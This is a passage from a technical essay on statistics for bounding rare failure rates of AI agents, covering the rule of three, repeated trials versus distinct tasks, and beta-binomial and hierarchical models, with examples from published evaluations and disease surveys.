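The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(μ̂(1 − μ̂)/n) and μ̂ is the observed failure rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. When μ̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

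In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem for language models on a 20-question test of tool use and on 15 problems from a mathematics competition. Some of the intervals had zero width because the model had got everything right or everything wrong, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues then measured how often the intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

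That average covers mostly middling success rates, and the shortfall is much worse for rare failures. With a true failure rate of 0.5% and 100 independent tasks, 61% of tests produce no failures. Each of those tests gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 39% of the time.

Two common refinements, the *bootstrap* and Miller's clustered standard error, still give an uncertainty of zero when a record has no failures. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results, so if every result is a success, every new sample is too. The clustered standard error, designed for groups of related questions, adds up products of the results' deviations from their average, and with no failures every deviation is zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that neither the plain nor the clustered formula gave reliable intervals on small sets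 of grouped questions, while a Bayesian model that included the groups did.

For independent questions, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson* interval, a modified normal approximation that still has a sensible width when there are no failures. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary. That criticism is fair when the goal is for intervals to contain the true rate 95% of the time on average across many rates, but the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is the better choice for a one-sided safety bound after a clean record. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, and an agent with a failure rate just above that would produce a clean record in about 6.7% of large tests, more than the intended 5%.

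### Prior beliefs and best guesses

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The choice among reasonable priors hardly affects the estimate when the test produces many failures, but it can determine the estimate when there are none.

Winkler and colleagues show this with the 167 patients. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, puts 95% of the probability below 1.8%, almost exactly the rule-of-three bound. Other priors that statisticians also call uninformative put this bound lower, in some cases arbitrarily close to zero. A prior based on experience with the old agent, with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, lowers it to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. An evaluator who reports a low Bayesian bound after a clean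 record therefore has to defend the prior as well as the test.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as a best guess. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound, 3/13,000, as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. Using the average of a distribution based on expert advice put it at about 5%, so the seemingly cautious error rate had made the disorder look less likely. Likewise, 3/n suits the claim that an agent's failure rate is no higher than some limit, but forecasting how many files the agent will delete requires a best estimate of that rate.

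### What n counts

The rule of three requires n independent observations of whatever the claim is about. In Design A, n could be the 10,000 runs or the 20 tasks. The exact bound is 0.03% with n = 10,000 and 13.9% with n = 20, which is more than 460 times as high.

Published safety results often leave the choice between counting prompts and counting responses unclear. Kaur describes Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report counts a prompt once if any of the five was harmful. The four prompts could therefore represent from 4 to 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive single responses, so a claim about use needs the rate per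 response, which nobody can calculate from the published numbers.

In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and attempts. None of the documents described how strongly the outcomes of repeated or related attempts tended to agree.

Red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, raises the same problem. An expert may send a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one observation, because a poor opening idea can spoil all hundred attempts. A second observation requires someone to start from scratch without knowing about the first campaign.

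### Why repeats make a clean record more likely

A short calculation shows why the number of runs should not be used as n when tasks are repeated. Suppose an evaluator draws one task at random and runs it m times. If the task's failure probability is p, all m runs succeed with probability (1 − p)^m. Averaged over tasks, the chance of m successes is E[(1 − p)^m]. If the evaluator instead draws m different tasks and runs each once, the chance is (1 − μ)^m, where μ is the mean of p over tasks.

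*Jensen's inequality* connects the two. If the graph of a function curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The function (1 − p)^m curves upwards between 0 and 1, because its second derivative, m(m − 1)(1 − p)^(m−2), is never negative. The average of p is μ, so

E[(1 − p)^m] ≥ (1 − μ)^m.

For m of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if every task has the same failure probability. With two runs, the gap is exactly the between-task variance:

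E[(1 − p)²] = (1 − μ)² + σ_b².

In the running example, where 1% of tasks fail half the time, the probability of succeeding on two different tasks is 0.995² = 0.990025. Adding σ_b² = 0.002475 gives 0.9925, the probability of succeeding on two runs of one task. The difference is small for two runs but grows with more runs. The chance of 500 successes is 8% on 500 different tasks and 99% on one task repeated 500 times, because the agent always passes the repeated task unless it is one of the 1% that fail half the time.

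Applying the inequality to each of n tasks gives

chance of a clean record = (E[(1 − p)^m])^n ≥ (1 − μ)^(nm).

An evaluator who applies the rule of three to all nm runs assumes the right-hand side, which understates how likely an agent with failure rate μ was to pass. A clean record is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe agent would have been unlikely to produce it, so repeating tasks gives weaker evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks.

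This problem also arises in testing conventional software. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) analysed failure-free testing of a nuclear power plant's protection system. They found that assuming independent tests can make the assessment "extremely optimistic", because the assumption ignores the possibility that even unreliable software was very likely to pass.

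### The bound without assumptions

An evaluator who knows nothing about how p_i varies can still derive a bound by considering the worst case. For any p between 0 and 1 and any m of at least 1, (1 − p)^m is no larger than 1 − p. Averaging over tasks gives E[(1 − p)^m] ≤ 1 − μ, and therefore

(1 − μ)^(nm) ≤ chance of a clean record ≤ (1 − μ)^n.

The upper limit is reached when every task either always fails or never does. In that case the first run of a task settles the matter and the other m − 1 runs repeat the answer. A bound that is safe against every possible pattern must allow for this one, so n clean tasks support only

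μ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where n is the number of tasks, however often the evaluator ran each of them.

For 20 tasks the bound is 13.9%, both after one run of each task and after Design A's 10,000 runs. But after 500 clean runs of one task, the rule of three puts that task's own p_i below about 0.6%. A similar calculation for the 20 tasks together shows with 95% confidence that at most about 15% of all tasks fail more than 0.6% of the time, which a single run of each task could not show. However, the tasks in that 15% might fail every time, so the extra runs do not lower the bound on μ.

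The pooled figure of 0.03% is still a valid upper bound on the average failure rate of the 20 tested tasks, even if their failure probabilities differ. For a fixed list of tasks, the chance of a clean record is the product of the 20 values of (1 − p_i)^500, and for a given average this product is largest when all the p_i are equal. The mistake is to apply the figure to tasks outside the list, where it holds only if every task has the same failure probability.

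Even after an agent has completed 10,000 runs without a mistake, a bound of 13.9% allows for one task in seven failing every time. This is a realistic concern because tasks that always pass or always fail are common in the coding measurements of Zhou and colleagues. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in models solving mathematics problems generated from templates. Changing the names or places in a problem made little difference to how often the models failed. For some of the numbers in a template, however, failures were heavily concentrated at a few specific values, so repeating a problem with any other value would not reveal them.

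An evaluator may well have good reasons to believe that the true rate is far below 13.9%, but those reasons have to come from knowledge of how failures arise. For example, evidence that no task fails more than half the time would cut the bound to about 7%. Hierarchical models are a more systematic way to reach figures between 0.03% and 13.9%.

### Clean records in the running example

Design A produces no failures with probability 0.99^20, or 82%, and the pooled bound is then 0.03%, about one-seventeenth of the true rate. An evaluator who counts tasks instead will report a bound of 13.9%, which is correct but about 28 times the true rate. Neither bound would help a company that wants to know whether the agent fails more than once in a thousand requests.

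The clean record is only weak evidence that the agent is safe. Suppose an evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have the pattern of failure in the example. A perfectly safe agent always produces a clean record, and an agent with that pattern produces one 82% of the time. After 10,000 successful runs, the probability that the agent has the pattern falls only from 50% to 45%.

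Design B would produce 50 failures on average, and its chance of a clean record is 0.995^10,000, or about 2 in 10^22. With 50 failures, the exact upper bound would be about 0.63%, close to the true 0.5%. If Design B produced a clean record, the evaluator could report an upper bound of 0.03% without any assumption about how p_i varies, because each task is run only once and the number of runs therefore equals the number of tasks.

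Between the two designs, the chance of a misleading clean record falls quickly as tasks replace repeats:

| Tasks | Trials of each | Chance of a clean record | Assumption-free bound after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 82% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 1 | practically zero | 0.03% |

With 100 tasks, more than a third of tests would still miss the problem. With 1,000 tasks, a record with no failures would be very strong evidence against this pattern of failure, even though each task gets only ten runs.

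### When more trials help, and when only more tasks do

The running example is one case of a general *two-type* pattern, in which a share q of tasks are fragile and fail with probability p on each run, while the rest never fail. The overall failure rate μ is qp. A randomly drawn task passes all m runs if it is not fragile, which has probability 1 − q, or if it is fragile but happens to succeed every time, which has probability q(1 − p)^m. The chance that n tasks all pass is

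(1 − q + q(1 − p)^m)^n.

Adding tasks shrinks the whole expression, but adding trials shrinks only the term q(1 − p)^m. However large m becomes, the chance of missing every failure can't drop below (1 − q)^n, the chance that the test contains no fragile tasks.

Suppose an evaluator has run 20 tasks five times each and can now do ten times as many runs. The table shows the chance of seeing no failures if the evaluator adds more trials of the same tasks or adds new tasks. The overall failure rate is 0.5% in every row.

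| Pattern of failure | 20 tasks × 5 trials | 20 tasks × 50 trials | 200 tasks × 5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task fails 0.5% of the time | 61% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10% of tasks fail 5% of the time | 63% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 1% of tasks fail half the time | 82% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.5% of tasks always fail | 90% | 90% | 37% |

Extra trials help a great deal when p is small and q is large, because most tests then include fragile tasks but a few runs of each are unlikely to expose them. When q is small, the test probably includes no fragile task, so extra trials are unlikely to reveal a failure. In every row, adding tasks works at least as well as adding trials.

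The rule of three, applied within a task, gives the point at which repeats stop being useful. A fragile task has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3/p runs. That is about 60 runs for tasks that fail 5% of the time, while five are enough for tasks that fail half the time. Similarly, it takes about 3/q tasks, or 300 in the running example, to have the same 95% chance of including at least one fragile task.

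Veterinary scientists plan disease surveys in the same way, with herds in place of tasks and animals in place of trials. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* assumes that an infected herd has the virus in 30% of its animals, so testing nine animals per herd is enough to detect it with 95% confidence. The survey needs nine herds if 30% of herds are infected, but 62 if only 5% are, still with nine animals from each. Testing more animals in the original nine herds would not make up for leaving out the others.

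*Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids*, which concerns a fatal disease of deer, includes a survey plan that uses both ways of counting. The plan calls for tests on 3,000 animals, 30 from each of up to 100 sampling units. It gives 95% detection limits of 3% (3/100) for the share of infected units, 10% (3/30) for the share of infected animals within a unit, and 0.1% (3/3,000) for the share of infected animals in the whole population. The last limit assumes that all the animals are independent, which would be reasonable if the disease were equally common everywhere. The overall share would also be 0.1% if 1% of equal-sized units were infected and 10% of the animals in each infected unit had the disease. In that case, however, the two-type formula gives the survey a 38% chance of finding no infected animals, compared with the 5% the plan allows.

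An evaluator of an AI system seldom knows q or p before the test, and cannot work them out from a clean record. A very safe agent would probably produce no failures, but so would an agent whose fragile tasks are rare enough for the test to miss them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds explanations that involve possible flaws in the test. All the inputs may have been easy, the procedure that generates them may systematically avoid the region where the software fails, or the grader may not recognise a failure. Running the same tasks more times rules out none of these explanations, so the evaluator needs other evidence. A few failures can even make the evaluator more confident, because they show that the test can find them.

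## Hierarchical models of failure across tasks

Design A produced no failures, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% with no assumptions, or 0.03% if the evaluator assumes that every task has the same failure probability. A *hierarchical model* gives results between these two bounds. It gives each task its own failure probability p_i and assumes that these probabilities follow a distribution of a chosen form, which the evaluator fits to the test results. When there are no failures, the result depends largely on the chosen form.

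### The beta-binomial model

The simplest such model for repeated trials has two steps. First, the model draws each task's failure probability p_i from a *beta distribution*. Second, the system attempts the task m times and fails each time with probability p_i, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with density at p proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Setting both parameters to 1 makes the density flat, and an α far below 1 puts most tasks' p_i close to zero.

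Nobody observes p_i, so the evaluator averages over it. The chance of x failures in m trials of a random task is then

C(m, x) × B(α + x, β + m − x) / B(α, β),

where C(m, x) is the number of ways to choose which x trials fail, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability under the beta curve equal 1. This is the *beta-binomial distribution*.

The overall failure rate is the mean of the curve, and the intraclass correlation depends only on the sum of the parameters:

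μ = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

When α + β is 1, ρ is 0.5, and when α + β is 99, ρ is 0.01. The running example has μ = 0.5% and ρ of about 0.50. The beta distribution with that μ and ρ has α of about 0.005 and β of about 1.005.

To fit the model, an evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts of failures most probable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, recommend this over an earlier method that converted each task's count to a rate and sorted the rates into bins. When they simulated tasks with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the binned method put too many of the probabilities near zero. Fitting the counts directly also works when some tasks have more trials than others.

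Fitted distributions can predict success rates much more accurately than raw rates can. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five trials per task to predict how often models would succeed over 60 attempts at the same task. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, predictions from fitted beta distributions were off by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Treating each task's observed rate as its true probability gave an average error of 13.7 points. On mathematics contests with only 30 problems each, the errors were 4.8 and 12.9 points, respectively.

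### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model also improves the estimate for each single task by using the results from the others. Suppose μ is 2% and ρ is 0.05, so α + β is 19 and α is 0.38. One task fails once in five runs. Its observed rate is 20%, but few tasks of this kind fail that often, and five runs are weak evidence that this one does. The model's estimate is

(α + x)/(α + β + m) = (0.38 + 1)/(19 + 5) = 5.8%.

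This is a weighted average of the task's own rate and the overall rate, where the task's own rate has weight m/(α + β + m), here 5/24. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. A task with no failures in five runs gets an estimate of 1.6% instead of zero. A task with 20 failures in 100 runs gets an estimate of 17%, because with that many runs its own rate has most of the weight. Pooling has little effect when ρ is high. At 0.74, the median in Zhou and colleagues' coding data, five runs would give the task's own rate 93% of the weight.

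The alternative is to analyse every task separately. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each prompt its own beta prior and treat the prompts as unrelated, which they describe as a practical starting point. This is reasonable for their purpose of measuring how a system behaves on a fixed set of prompts with several runs of each, but it would fail badly for Design B. With the common default prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), a task that succeeds on its only run has an expected failure rate of 0.5/2, or 25%. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, combining the separate analyses would give an average failure rate of 25%, with a margin of about half a percentage point. A hierarchical model avoids this because it uses the other 9,999 successes as evidence about each task.

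### Logistic mixed models

A *logistic mixed model* allows for more sources of variation than the beta-binomial. It works with the log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. The basic version is

ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = a + u_i,

where a is the log-odds for a typical task, and u_i is a *random effect*, a deviation that each task draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An evaluator can add further terms:

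log-odds of failure = a + task family + task + model + grader.

The family term raises or lowers the failure rates of all tasks with the same template or theme. The model term lets one analysis cover several AI systems, so each system's results help show which tasks are hard. The grader term distinguishes strict grading from frequent failures by the system, provided that more than one grader has scored comparable runs. Without the grader term, as Kher and colleagues note, a random grader's errors become part of p_i, which then describes the system and the grader together.

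The log-odds scale can mislead, partly because the median task's failure rate may be far below the mean rate across tasks. With a = −7 and σ = 3, the median task fails in 0.09% of runs, but μ is 2.3%, about 25 times as high, because a few tasks with large positive deviations account for most of the failures. An evaluator who converts a back into a probability and reports it as the overall failure rate would report 0.09% instead of 2.3%.

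Software often calculates the intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale as σ²/(σ² + π²/3), where π²/3 is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. In the same example, this gives 0.73, while the ρ that determines the design effect is 0.33.

Models with many terms need data in which the terms vary separately. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted such models to 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks, with terms for the task, the language model and the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools. Few combinations of task, model and scaffold had repeated runs, so they could not separate the effects of specific combinations from random variation between runs. They used priors that discourage extreme values because variance estimates become unstable when data are sparse, especially when agents almost always succeed, as in tests for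 rare failures, or almost always fail.

They also measured how reliably a benchmark ranks language models regardless of scaffold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that even infinitely many new tasks would raise the score by at most 0.097. The gain was limited mainly because each benchmark covered only two or three scaffolds. This limit doesn't apply when evaluating one finished agent, because the scaffold is part of the system under test. But a claim about a model in any scaffold needs more scaffolds as well as more tasks.

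### Evidence from a clean record

The beta-binomial gives a simple formula for the chance that a random task passes all m trials:

E[(1 − p)^m] = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1).

Each factor is the chance that a trial succeeds, given that all the earlier trials succeeded. After j successes in a row, the chance that the next trial fails is α/(α + β + j), which shrinks as j grows. For the beta distribution that matches the running example, this chance starts at 0.5%, falls to 0.05% after ten successes and is 0.001% by the 500th trial.

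When α is small, each factor is close to exp(−α/(β + j)). Multiplying the factors for all m trials and all n tasks gives

chance of a clean record ≈ exp(−nα Σ 1/(β + j)), with j running from 0 to m − 1.

The exponent measures the strength of the evidence. It is proportional to the number of tasks, but each extra trial per task adds a smaller term to the sum than the one before. For β = 1 the sum is about ln m + 0.58. For large β it is about ln(1 + m/β), so repeated trials are almost as informative as new tasks until m approaches β, after which the sum grows logarithmically.

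With 20 tasks, 500 trials each and β = 1, the sum is 6.79. The chance of seeing no failures is 5% when 20 × α × 6.79 is about 3. That gives an α of 0.022 and an upper bound on μ of 2.2%. Adding 20 more tasks would roughly halve the bound. To halve it with repeats alone, the evaluator would need about 446,000 trials of each task, or 8.9 million in total.

Even this slow growth depends on the beta curve, which includes tasks whose p_i is small enough to survive any number of trials. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved more generally in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the share of tasks that never produce the outcome in m trials falls as a power of m if the density of p near zero follows a power law and, under mild conditions, only then. Repeated attempts to draw harmful answers from several leading models, using 159 prompts, fitted this pattern. Llama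 3 8B was an exception because every prompt succeeded within the attempts allowed, leaving no group of highly resistant prompts to slow the curve.

The running example also differs from the beta curve in that 99% of its tasks never produce a failure. The beta distribution with the same μ and ρ gives Design A a 50% chance of a clean record, but the real chance is 82%. An evaluator could therefore know μ and ρ exactly and still misjudge how often an unsafe agent would pass.

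### How the assumed shape decides the bound

A clean record gives no information about β, because the model fits it perfectly at any β if α is close enough to zero. The evaluator therefore has to assume a β, and the bound depends on that choice. The table shows the 95% upper bound on μ after three clean tests of 10,000 runs each. The value of ρ is approximate.

| Assumed β | ρ | 20 tasks × 500 trials | 1,000 tasks × 10 trials | 10,000 tasks × 1 trial |
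|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (tasks always or never fail) | 1 | 13.9% | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.5% | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.37% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Infinite (all tasks alike) | 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The choice of β changes the bound by a factor of more than 460 for Design A and by a factor of ten with 1,000 tasks. It makes no difference with one trial per task.

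The true rate in the running example is 0.5%, so an evaluator who assumed a β of 10 or 100 after Design A's clean record would report a bound that is too low. If β were 100, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% would have about a 1.5 in 100 million chance of a clean record, so a clean record would be overwhelming evidence against that rate. With β = 1, the same agent would have a clean record half the time.

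A full Bayesian analysis puts a prior on β instead of fixing it. The result still depends on an assumption about β, but that assumption is less visible. If no failures have been observed, the posterior bound is a weighted combination of the rows in the table, and the weights depend largely on the prior.

### Data that would identify the shape

To learn the shape of the curve, an evaluator needs to observe failures across many tasks, with several trials per task. Tironi and colleagues state that with m trials per task, the results depend on the curve only through its first m *moments*, the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^m. Two trials per task are therefore enough to find α and β if the curve is a beta distribution, but not to check that it is.

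The running example shows the difference. Its pattern and the matching beta distribution have the same first two moments, so two trials per task could never tell them apart. With 1,000 tasks and ten trials each, they predict clearly different results:

| Failures in ten trials | Tasks expected under the beta distribution | Tasks expected if 1% fail half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
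| 3 to 7 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| 8 to 10 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Both patterns produce about 50 failures in total. Under the beta distribution, half of the tasks with any failures fail only once or twice, while in the running example nearly all such tasks fail between three and seven times. An evaluator could usually tell which pattern fits better, even with only 10 to 15 failing tasks.

If the failure rate were one in 10,000, the same test would produce one failure on average, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing about the shape.

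### Fitted models in practice

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, set out the case for mixed models in the report behind NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. They tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). They compared three ways of calculating 95% intervals:

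- A simple average, with a standard error based on the number of questions, gave intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.
- A method that uses the repeated trials of each question but fits no model gave narrower intervals in both cases.
- A mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, with similar central estimates.

Mixed models get their extra precision from extra assumptions, and Keller and colleagues found that the models gave correct results when those assumptions fit the data. An evaluator can check the fit far more easily when right and wrong answers are both common than when failures are rare.

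Hierarchical models also divide the variance into variation within questions and variation between them. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", a test of logical validity. Results on the penguin task were more consistent within each question and varied more between questions. Repeats would therefore add less on that task, but the average scores don't show this difference.

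In *HiBayES*, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend Bayesian hierarchical models for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Partial pooling makes such small samples usable by drawing on results from related tests, so it doesn't help an evaluator whose only data are 20 tasks without a failure.

One of their examples shows how pooling affects an overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. A plain average over all items is about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning items. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Either figure is right for a deployed system only if it weights coding and reasoning in the same proportions as users' requests.

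Luettgau and colleagues also say that conventional error bars are overconfident because they are narrower than the hierarchical intervals. But they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide by definition. Ordinary 95% intervals for those two scores would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as the hierarchical ones.

Their results on agents are more relevant to rare failures. They ran four AI models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, with about ten repeats per task and 11,650 results in all. Most tasks had a success rate close to 0 or 1, and a beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial one. In their equations, both statistical models give each task a difficulty that all the AI models share. The beta-binomial adds a separate success probability for each combination of task, AI model and reasoning effort, so its better fit suggests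 that different AI models often fail on different tasks.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found a similar result on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of tool-using agents. They started with a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, and added one parameter for variation beyond what binomial sampling predicts. This markedly improved the fit on both tests. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but they found that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty.

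*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover known security flaws, repeated the comparison. The beta-binomial version of the Rasch model scored 155 points higher than the binomial version on a measure of predictive accuracy, a difference of more than seven standard errors. Adding a parameter for how sharply each flaw separates strong models from weak ones made no clear difference.

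None of these studies concerns a rare safety failure. The closest data come from *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), which tested two small models on 5,694 safety prompts, running each prompt five times and then, in a separate test, 150 times. The share of responses that were unsafe hardly changed, but many more prompts produced at least one unsafe response.

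| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with any failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with any failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prediction for 150 runs from a beta distribution matched to the 5-run figures | about 1,460 | about 210 |

The last row is calculated from the published totals. The beta distribution predicts Qwen's result to within about 6% but falls well short for Gemma, whose failures are rarer. Chance may explain part of the gap, because the Gemma prediction is based on only 84 prompts. The matched distributions have a ρ of about 0.63 for Qwen and 0.48 for Gemma. Gemma's failure rate and ρ are both close to those of the running example, so a ρ near 0.5 is at least realistic for a failure that occurs in one in 160 responses.

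Grading errors could also explain the gap. In a check of 200 responses, the automatic grader agreed with a human 80% of the time. If it wrongly marked one safe response in 10,000 as unsafe, about 80 harmless Gemma prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs. Such errors look just like many tasks with tiny failure probabilities, so an evaluator who wants to know the shape of the curve near zero needs a person to check the failures.

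### Small groups that a smooth curve can miss

Critics of these models object that a smooth curve fitted to common outcomes may miss a small group of tasks that behaves differently. Suppose that in 99.5% of tasks p_i follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution, with an average failure rate of 1%, while the other 0.5% of tasks always fail. The true μ is about 1.5%. A test of 200 tasks has a 37% chance of including none from the second group. The evaluator would then fit the first group closely and report a rate near 1%. The fitted curve would also imply that practically no task fails more than half the time, although one task in 200 always fails.

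Kazdan and colleagues describe a related problem in predicting the results of many attempts from a few. They consider a case where the share of unsolved problems is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly. If the share after k attempts is 0.99/k + 0.01/k^0.1, the second term is 4% of the total after five attempts but more than 80% after 1,000. A forecast based on the first few attempts would miss the second term. More data of the same kind would not correct a wrong choice of curve, because the fit converges to what they call a "pseudo-true" answer, the best available within the chosen family.

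Ecologists have argued over the same difficulty for decades. They estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch each animal, but some animals are so hard to catch that they never appear in the data. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) shows that reasonable models of these differences can fit the same data equally well and give very different population sizes, even with very large samples. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) adds that the data can identify the population size if the capture probabilities are assumed to follow one family of distributions, but can't show which family is right. *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2009) argues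 in reply that an analysis based on the moments of the distribution can overcome the problem.

AI evaluators have one advantage over ecologists because they know how many tasks they ran, including those that never failed. They can therefore estimate μ from a random sample of tasks without knowing the curve. They do need the curve to predict what more trials would show, or to derive a bound from repeated runs without a failure.

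One reply to the objection is to use a more flexible curve. Tironi and colleagues allow a mixture of up to four beta distributions, adding a component only if it improves the fit enough by a standard criterion. 95% of their fits had a single component, but this is weak evidence that one curve is enough, because most of the data sets had only 30 to 53 tasks. On the 3,600 questions, every fit with five trials per question had one component, but 75% of fits had two or more once there were at least 35 trials per question. Detecting a second group can therefore take thousands of tasks with dozens of trials each, and no mixture can detect a group that is missing from the sample.

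A *zero-inflated* model is a mixture designed for rare failures. It assumes that a share 1 − q of tasks never fail and that the failure probabilities of the remaining, "fragile" tasks follow a continuous distribution. This suits the running example better than a single beta distribution, but it gives a weaker bound when no failures are observed, because repeating a task that cannot fail adds no evidence. If the failure probabilities of fragile tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, observing no failures in Design A gives an upper bound of about 14% on q and 7.0% on μ. A single beta distribution with β = 1 gives an upper bound of 2.2% on μ from the same data.

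Evaluators can also run a *posterior predictive check*, which compares the real results with new results simulated from the fitted model. In the running example, with enough failures, the check would show that the beta distribution predicts too many tasks with one or two failures. The check is useless when no failures have been observed, because every model with a low enough failure rate predicts that result.

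Checking the prior is more informative in that case. The evaluator works out what the assumed curve implies about tasks in general and judges whether that is believable. The curve with β = 1, at its bound of 2.2%, implies that about 5% of tasks fail more than a tenth of the time, while the curve with β = 100, at its bound of 0.08%, implies that fewer than one task in a million fails that often. Someone who knows how linked folders can mislead an agent would probably reject the second curve, however convenient it is statistically.

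Luettgau and colleagues suggest basing priors on results from earlier models or similar tests, and stating them openly so that others can challenge them. Their own GAIA analysis shows why a prior should be reconsidered for each use. Its prior for α + β has a mean of 10, which has little effect with 11,650 results. But fixing α + β at 10 after Design A found no failures would give an upper bound of just under 0.4%, below the true rate of 0.5%.

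When a test has produced no failures, the evaluator can report the bound under several priors and state the assumption behind each. For Design A, the bound is 13.9% with no assumption about the shape of the distribution, 7.0% with the zero-inflated model, 2.2% with β = 1 and 0.08% with β = 100. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses the worst prior consistent with what the evaluator can justify. If the claim holds only with β = 100, the evaluator needs independent evidence that no small group of tasks fails often.

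## When different tasks are not independent or representative

With one trial per task, the bound after observing no failures no longer depends on assumptions about how p_i varies, but it still depends on where the tasks came from. Design B draws 10,000 tasks independently from the deployment distribution, but a developer who needs 10,000 prompts may instead write 50 templates and have a program fill in the customers, projects and folders. An agent that mishandles one prompt will often mishandle others from the same template, so these 10,000 prompts may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent tasks.

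### Families, tasks and trials

Prompts that share a template, source or theme form a *family*. Suppose an evaluator draws F families at random, takes t tasks from each and runs each task m times. The variance formula then has three terms:

Var(estimate) = σ_f²/F + σ_t²/(Ft) + σ_w²/(Ftm).

Here σ_f² is the variance of the families' average failure rates, and σ_t² is the variance of p_i among tasks in the same family, averaged over families. They add up to the between-task variance σ_b². Extra trials shrink only the last term, extra tasks from the same families shrink the last two, and new families shrink all three.

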